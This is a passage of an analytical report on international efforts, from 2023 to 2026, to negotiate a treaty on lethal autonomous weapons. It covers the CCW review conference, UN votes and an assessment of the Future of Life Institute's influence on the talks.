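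Munro and Hehir made fun of delegates who said that a General Assembly treaty would be less inclusive than one from the CCW, asking how 193 members could be less inclusive than 127. The delegates had a serious point, though, because a majority in the General Assembly can open negotiations but cannot make any state join the resulting treaty. To a military planner, inclusiveness means the share of the world's autonomous weapons that the treaty covers, which could be small.

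FLI's own guide names manufacturers in the United States, China, Turkey, Israel and Russia. It lists the American, Israeli and Russian governments as opponents of a treaty. It counts China and Turkey as supporters, but China's support is conditional and Turkey preferred the CCW. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed representatives from every UN regional group. Some of the representatives argued that any agreement would have less impact without the states that use the weapons or are likely to.

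FLI replies that treaties also influence states that stay outside them. It claims in its guide that the United States, Russia and China never ratified the 1997 landmine treaty but adopted policies to limit anti-personnel mines anyway. The president of the Red Cross similarly argued in Vienna that treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them. FLI's claim was largely true of the United States for many years, but it is hard to defend for Russia, whose forces have laid anti-personnel mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

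The landmine precedent has also weakened since FLI published the guide. Blanchard and Goussac record that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all moved in 2025 to leave or suspend the treaty, citing their security. The first five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. All six had accepted the ban even though Russia had not, but they stopped accepting it when the threat from Russia grew. By FLI's count, Estonia and Poland already oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

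Aguirre's answer to governments in this position was that a treaty "would not in any way preclude countries from developing defences". This is true in a narrow sense, because FLI's proposal would normally allow a gun that shoots down incoming drones. But for many armies, defence includes the ability to strike back with the same kind of weapon, and FLI's treaty would forbid that whenever the weapon targets people.

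The rest of FLI's case still has some merit, because a treaty could restrain mid-level producers and reduce supplies to armed groups. According to the guide, the United States and China might also informally agree to respect the treaty's core principles. None of this would resolve Gberie's fear of powerful states that stay outside the treaty, and FLI would be more persuasive if it admitted this.

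### Can talks start without a definition?

Some governments say that states must agree on what an autonomous weapon is before they negotiate. FLI calls this a "red herring", and Aguirre called it an excuse for inaction. The British government had declined to adopt even a working definition, saying that one would be "a gift to our adversaries". FLI relies on two precedents.

The convention on cluster munitions supports the modest claim that talks can begin first. In Oslo in February 2007, a group of states promised to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and they settled which ones those were only in Dublin in May 2008. But postponing the definition did not make it less important. The final text exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, as long as each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and hit a single target, and can destroy and deactivate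 itself electronically. By defining the weapon, the states decided how much the treaty would ban. (The exempted submunitions pick out their own targets by sensor, so they would count as autonomous weapons in the ICRC's wide sense.)

The Oslo group's members had also signed up to the aim in advance, while the United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed away. A General Assembly negotiation might lack that advantage. Officials interviewed by Blanchard and Goussac thought the same treaty showed that arms control sometimes needs a disaster first, and pointed to Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006. Autonomous weapons have not yet caused a comparable disaster that everyone recognises.

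The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a weaker precedent. Munro and Hehir describe it as "highly effective despite not providing a definition of bioweapons". It doesn't list banned germs, but it forbids states to hold biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. This test separates medical research from weapons work, but it would not separate a ship's missile defence from a drone that hunts people, because both are weapons and FLI wants to keep one of them legal. As for its effectiveness, the Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it.

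Kmentt told Bloomberg that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work" for autonomous weapons, because they combine technologies that also have civilian uses. Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*, took Kmentt to mean that governments may have to make do with export controls and existing humanitarian law. That is a surprising view from the conference's organiser, but it is easier to understand in light of a webinar two weeks earlier, where Kmentt and the other panellists agreed that a treaty should focus on the role that people must play. Such a treaty would not need to list devices, but it would have to define that role, and the meaning of "meaningful human control" is still unsettled.

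FLI is therefore right that the lack of a definition is no reason to refuse to talk. Its argument is strongest for its ban on weapons that target people, because negotiators can understand that rule fairly well from the start. The Geneva experts did some of the work that FLI had said could wait. Their final report in September 2026 included a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

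### The American alternative

The United States said in 2021 that international humanitarian law, together with national measures to implement it, was sufficient. On this view, the law already governs autonomous weapons because it governs the people who use them. A commander may not attack civilians with a rifle, a missile or a robot, and remains responsible in every case. Armies, on this view, need help meeting these duties with unfamiliar technology.

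The American political declaration of 2023 offers that help. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains it paragraph by paragraph. Steene, a policy adviser at the Pentagon, helped develop the declaration. Endorsing states agree that military AI should operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control". They should review its legality, test it thoroughly, train operators not to trust it too readily, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems. They should also be able to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024.

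This position has two strengths. As Steene and Jenks note, the fundamental principles of the law of war bind every state as customary law, including states that would never join a new treaty. The American declaration also covers more technology, because it applies to decision aids as well as weapons. People in Vienna talked a lot about Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used to suggest human targets in Gaza, though Israel disputes this account. FLI's treaty would probably not cover such a program, because one that suggests targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon.

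But the declaration forbids nothing. It lists measures that states "should" take, and Steene and Jenks stress that it adds no legal obligations. FLI objects in its guide that the declaration does not rule out even weapons beyond human control. Aguirre granted in Vienna that voluntary measures are often well-intentioned, but doubted that they would do anything to stop the weapons from spreading. The complaint that the declaration's supporters make about a treaty also applies to the declaration, since neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

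Existing law is also less definite than the American view implies. The ICRC derives its limits on time and area from general rules that do not mention them, and a government can read the same rules and find no such limits.

Norway's speaker in Vienna, the state secretary Eivind Vad Petersson, seems to have combined the two positions. Munro and Hehir reported with some dismay that Norway had sided with Russia in finding existing law sufficient. According to Computer Weekly's fuller account, Petersson said that the law already applies, that a binding instrument should clarify how, and that states should also ban weapons outside any human control. The second account is more likely, since FLI itself listed Norway among the supporters of a treaty three months later. Munro and Hehir may have mistaken Petersson's first point for his full argument.

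### Blanchard's "false choice"

Alexander Blanchard, a SIPRI researcher who wrote the interview study with Goussac, argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that debate has stalled because diplomats talk as if the only question were whether to negotiate a binding treaty. He calls this a "ban or bust" mentality. In private, they weigh many other questions, such as how strict the rules should be, whether to include human rights, and whether a political declaration could prepare the way for law. Norway fits this description, if Computer Weekly is right, and so does Austria, which had agreed to help chair the working groups of the American declaration a month before it hosted the Vienna conference.

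The criticism applies to FLI, which presents voluntary measures mostly as a distraction. FLI could answer that weak agreements sometimes take the place of strong ones. Some officials interviewed by Blanchard and Goussac shared this fear, saying that governments with modest ambitions might use even a weak result to argue that they had done their part. The weak mandate that the CCW adopted in December 2021 gives grounds for this fear.

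Diplomats can hold subtle views, but they still have to vote yes or no on a mandate to negotiate. Blanchard also concedes that more openness might reveal deeper disagreement instead of common ground. The argument is more useful against Aguirre's "dead end" claim. Blanchard and Goussac advise every state that wants an agreement, in any forum, to build on the draft text that the CCW's experts have been writing in Geneva. If the General Assembly opens negotiations, delegates may well start from that text.

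## Did the conferences bring a treaty closer, and how much was the institute's doing?

### Two votes in 2023 and two days in 2025

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in the year of the Belén conference. Austria led the drafting. The Assembly votes on disarmament texts twice, first in the First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and then in plenary session, and people often confuse the two results. On 1 November 2023 the committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. On 22 December the plenary adopted it as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The lower vote in favour probably doesn't mean that support had fallen, since small delegations often miss votes that late in December.

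The resolution's preamble acknowledges the Costa Rican conference, along with other meetings held that year. But the resolution asked for far less than the Belén governments had. It told the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and to write a report. The United States could support this more limited request, and it voted for the resolution.

A further resolution, 79/62, led to informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. States without a seat in the CCW could take part, but the meeting could not make decisions and did not replace the talks in Geneva. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing under that resolution by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, explained the mandate of the CCW's expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The briefing called this wording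 "a carefully crafted formula". It allowed supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary guidelines to work on the same text.

Munro and Hehir sent their subscribers a "New York Readout" two weeks after the consultations. They then published no issues of FLI's main regular publication for diplomats for ten months, until April 2026, while the Geneva text was being drafted.

### What the Geneva experts agreed in 2026

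The expert group held its last two sessions in 2026, one in March and one in August and September. It worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair kept revising. According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, just over 40 states supported negotiations on the basis of this draft when the March session opened, and over 70 did by the end of the week. A group of African states was among those that joined.

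The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September, but only after Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. According to Human Rights Watch, they removed references to design and development, ethics, any international law other than humanitarian law, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In April, Munro and Hehir had named those last four qualities among the principles behind meaningful human control.

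Another item on FLI's April list stayed in the final report, which calls on states to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The report also says that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The overlap does not show that FLI shaped the text, because FLI most likely took its list from the chair's draft.

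The experts had agreed on much of the lower tier of a two-tier treaty and almost none of the upper one. The Red Cross complained in a working paper that the experts had mostly restated general principles. FLI wants bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. The first ban had wide support but was left out of the final text, and the second also remained unsettled.

### FLI goes back to the CCW

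On 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's week of national leaders' visits, FLI co-sponsored a forum at Nigeria House in New York. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the other sponsors as the ICRC, the UN Human Rights Office, The Elders (a group of former statesmen and women) and the governments of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the CCW's review conference in November "must now decide to begin negotiations". Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, was more guarded, wanting rules that preserved human control but also assurance that restraint would not harm states' legitimate security interests.

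Hehir argued there that states had already agreed on a draft by consensus and that the "clear next step" was to launch treaty negotiations. She also cited overwhelming public support. The following month, FLI published a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control AI weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That result is less impressive than it looks, because "control" is easy to favour, and even the American government says it wants responsible use.

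FLI's account of the forum also appears beside Tegmark's 2015 post about the open letter, under a second headline in which government leaders call for treaty negotiations "for the first time". Governments had already called for negotiations three and a half years earlier in Belén, at a conference Tegmark attended.

At the forum, FLI asked states to negotiate in the CCW, although Aguirre had called it a dead end in Vienna in 2024 and asked them to negotiate in the General Assembly. There was a reasonable case for trying again, since the experts had produced a text and 70 of the CCW's 128 members said they were ready to negotiate on it. A visible failure could also persuade hesitant governments to negotiate elsewhere. But the consensus rule had not changed, and FLI did not say in its account of the forum what states should do if one of them used the rule to block agreement. Stop Killer Robots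 had published a fallback plan in August.

FLI probably moved towards its allies here. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (June 2026) had described the review conference as a chance to launch negotiations for a new protocol, and Belgium had long wanted to stay in the CCW. FLI could hardly have shared a platform with them that September if it had insisted on leaving the CCW.

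The General Assembly's First Committee also sent the question back to the CCW in Geneva. On 29 October it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, and China abstained. Almost the same number of states had voted yes in the committee in 2023, but for a much weaker request. India, Mali and Niger had voted no that year and no longer did, while the United States switched from yes to no.

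### The Seventh Review Conference

Delegates arrived in Geneva on 16 November with three rival plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the final decision. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years. The United States wanted five years to produce a non-binding document.

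| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | "Instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American working paper argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first two points are true of any voluntary text and are good reasons to have one, but they are not reasons against having a treaty as well.

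Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In an interview with Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributed this to a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and spent the week in informal session, as the CCW's annual meeting had in 2024.

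A clear majority still supported Schialer's plan early in the week. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, gives the most detailed account of what happened to it. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One proposal replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared, although nobody seemed to know what it meant.

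Supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol in stages overnight. The text changed first to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning it read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

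The noun in the Geneva text matters more than the verb that press reports concentrated on. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. That mandate named a convention, whereas the two o'clock text in Geneva would have let states negotiate an instrument that could end up as a set of guidelines. The commitment to a treaty had therefore disappeared before Russia won its last concession.

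Delegates told each other in the corridors that Russia's representative had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, the majority had given up the word "protocol" in exchange for wording on negotiations that Russia was never going to allow. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports a Brazilian diplomat's explanation that countries such as Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Austria's delegate had found the same reasoning unconvincing in 2021.

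According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. France wanted a "hybrid document". Germany, which in Vienna had seemed ready to leave the CCW, preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Most of these governments could rely on Russia to block binding rules.

The adopted mandate goes further than the earlier ones. Under the 2021 mandate, states asked the experts only for "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). From 2023 the experts worked on elements of an instrument, and now they must write the instrument. They must also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. But they make that recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Løvold concludes that both countries got what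 they wanted. This is roughly right for Russia, but the United States had asked for a decision that the instrument would not be binding, and did not get it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while allowing that it might fall short. Tegmark blamed the CCW's consensus principle for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". He complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states thought it enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". His criticism of the rule is fair, but Aguirre had made it in 2024, before FLI again asked for negotiations under that rule. Hehir told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that the weapons were now likely to spread because individuals and criminal groups can buy some of them or even build their own.

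### Is anyone planning to negotiate elsewhere?

Løvold wrote on the day the conference ended that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Two weeks later, neither FLI nor any government appears to have announced a plan to do so. Rauf expects the states most committed to a treaty to wait. He thinks an equivalent of the Oslo process, which produced the cluster munitions convention, depends on what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority is willing to act if they achieve little. The new mandate makes waiting easier because governments can point to the next session, on 1 March 2027.

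The fallback plan in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) relies on Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any member send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all members for their views and, if a majority (at least 65) agrees, must convene a conference open to every state. By September, 70 members were ready to negotiate, according to a Stop Killer Robots count that Human Rights Watch cites, so a proposal may already have enough support.

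This route could still fail at the adoption stage. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could not stop such a conference from opening, but it could attend and argue that nothing may pass without its agreement. Only the General Assembly or a stand-alone process would clearly avoid this problem. A stand-alone process would need a government willing to organise it, as Norway did for cluster munitions.

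### Why the numbers of supporters don't form a trend

Published figures for state support rose and then fell sharply in a little over two years because each counts something different, not because support itself changed that way. FLI counted 119 states in favour of negotiating a treaty in August 2024, and Munro and Hehir gave a figure of 130 in April 2026. Later, 163 states voted for the resolution. Three weeks after that vote, at the mid-point of the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

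The 130 are states whose national positions support a treaty in principle. In the same issue, Munro and Hehir wrote that "more than 70" supported opening negotiations on the experts' draft. A government can support a treaty in principle without supporting negotiations on that draft. China, for example, was included in FLI's 119 for its conditional support, but it abstained in October 2026.

The 98 governments were presumably counted at a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members, while the 130 were counted from all 193 UN members. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they made up 77 per cent of its membership, while the 130 made up 67 per cent of the UN's. The 163 votes for the resolution are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" without saying that it should be binding, so a government that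 wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it.

About 40 states were ready to negotiate at the start of March 2026, 70 at the end of that week and 76 in September. These counts are the most useful to compare because they measure nearly the same thing, and they show a real increase. The increase took place inside the CCW, and most of it came three years after the Belén conference and nearly two years after those in Freetown and Vienna.

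### Did Belén and Freetown change what governments did?

Most of the governments concerned had wanted a treaty before the conferences. The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group had called for one, and in March 2022 Costa Rica and Sierra Leone had both signed a working paper that set out a path to a new protocol. Each then hosted a conference that reached the same conclusion. The communiqués extended that commitment to neighbours that had said less, some of which had no seat in Geneva.

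Several governments pressed for a treaty after the Belén conference. All seven states behind the one-year plan had attended, with Brazil, Mexico and Panama as participants and Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand as observers. The six governments that sponsored the New York forum had attended too. The conference may well have helped diplomats get to know each other, but the governments' attendance doesn't show that it built this group, because governments that care about a subject also tend to go to meetings on it. Russia and the United States, which were not among the seven, had also been observers in Belén.

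The evidence is thinner for Freetown. Nigeria, the largest ECOWAS state, hosted the forum, and African states joined the call for negotiations in March 2026, though WILPF does not name them. None of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan was African. Mali and Niger voted no in 2023 but not in 2026; they may have changed their minds, abstained or stayed away. A proper test would compare each government's statements before and after its regional conference, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

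The conferences probably brought a treaty somewhat closer by making it normal to discuss autonomous weapons outside the CCW and giving the majority a common formula. They gave nobody a way to overcome a Russian veto, and they had no visible effect on the United States, which became more hostile.

### How much of this was FLI's work?

Host governments did the most. They chose the subject and the guests and issued the texts. Austria also led the 2023 resolution and joined both the forum and the one-year plan.

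Among outside organisations, the ICRC has the strongest claim to credit. FLI and many governments use its definition and a version of its two-tier design. In October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, which became everyone else's deadline. When the seven states made their proposal, Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser, described such drafts as a response to this appeal (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Lennane had an interest in crediting the ICRC, but the sequence of events supports his account.

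Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch did much of the steady campaign work, attending the Geneva sessions year after year, counting supporters, commenting on drafts and suggesting procedures. They didn't get what they asked for either. Stop Killer Robots had told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, but in November the states accepted such a mandate.

FLI's documented part is smaller. It consists of a statement in Belén, attendance and unspecified support in Freetown, three speakers in Vienna, a newsletter with a long gap, a guide, a database, some polling and the New York forum. No phrase in either communiqué or in the experts' report can be traced to FLI. The majority did not accept its most distinctive demand, that states leave the CCW, and FLI set it aside in 2026. FLI could offer the standing of AI researchers, which others could not, and it is good at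 getting attention. The Associated Press quoted Tegmark after the review conference and NPR quoted Hehir, but by then the delegates had decided.

Private lobbying is rarely recorded, so this account may underrate the influence of Hehir's team. A hallway conversation in Vienna, for example, could have changed a delegate's position. But the account may also underrate every other organisation that attended, and most of them sent people to these meetings more often.

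The New York forum is the strongest evidence of FLI's influence, because FLI sponsored it alongside six governments, whereas in Belén and Vienna its people spoke at conferences run by others. Within three weeks of the forum, four of those governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico) had joined a formal proposal for negotiations. But all four had wanted binding rules for years, and their diplomats were probably already working on a mandate, since the experts had finished their report at the start of the month. It is at least as likely that the governments used the forum to announce a policy they had already chosen.
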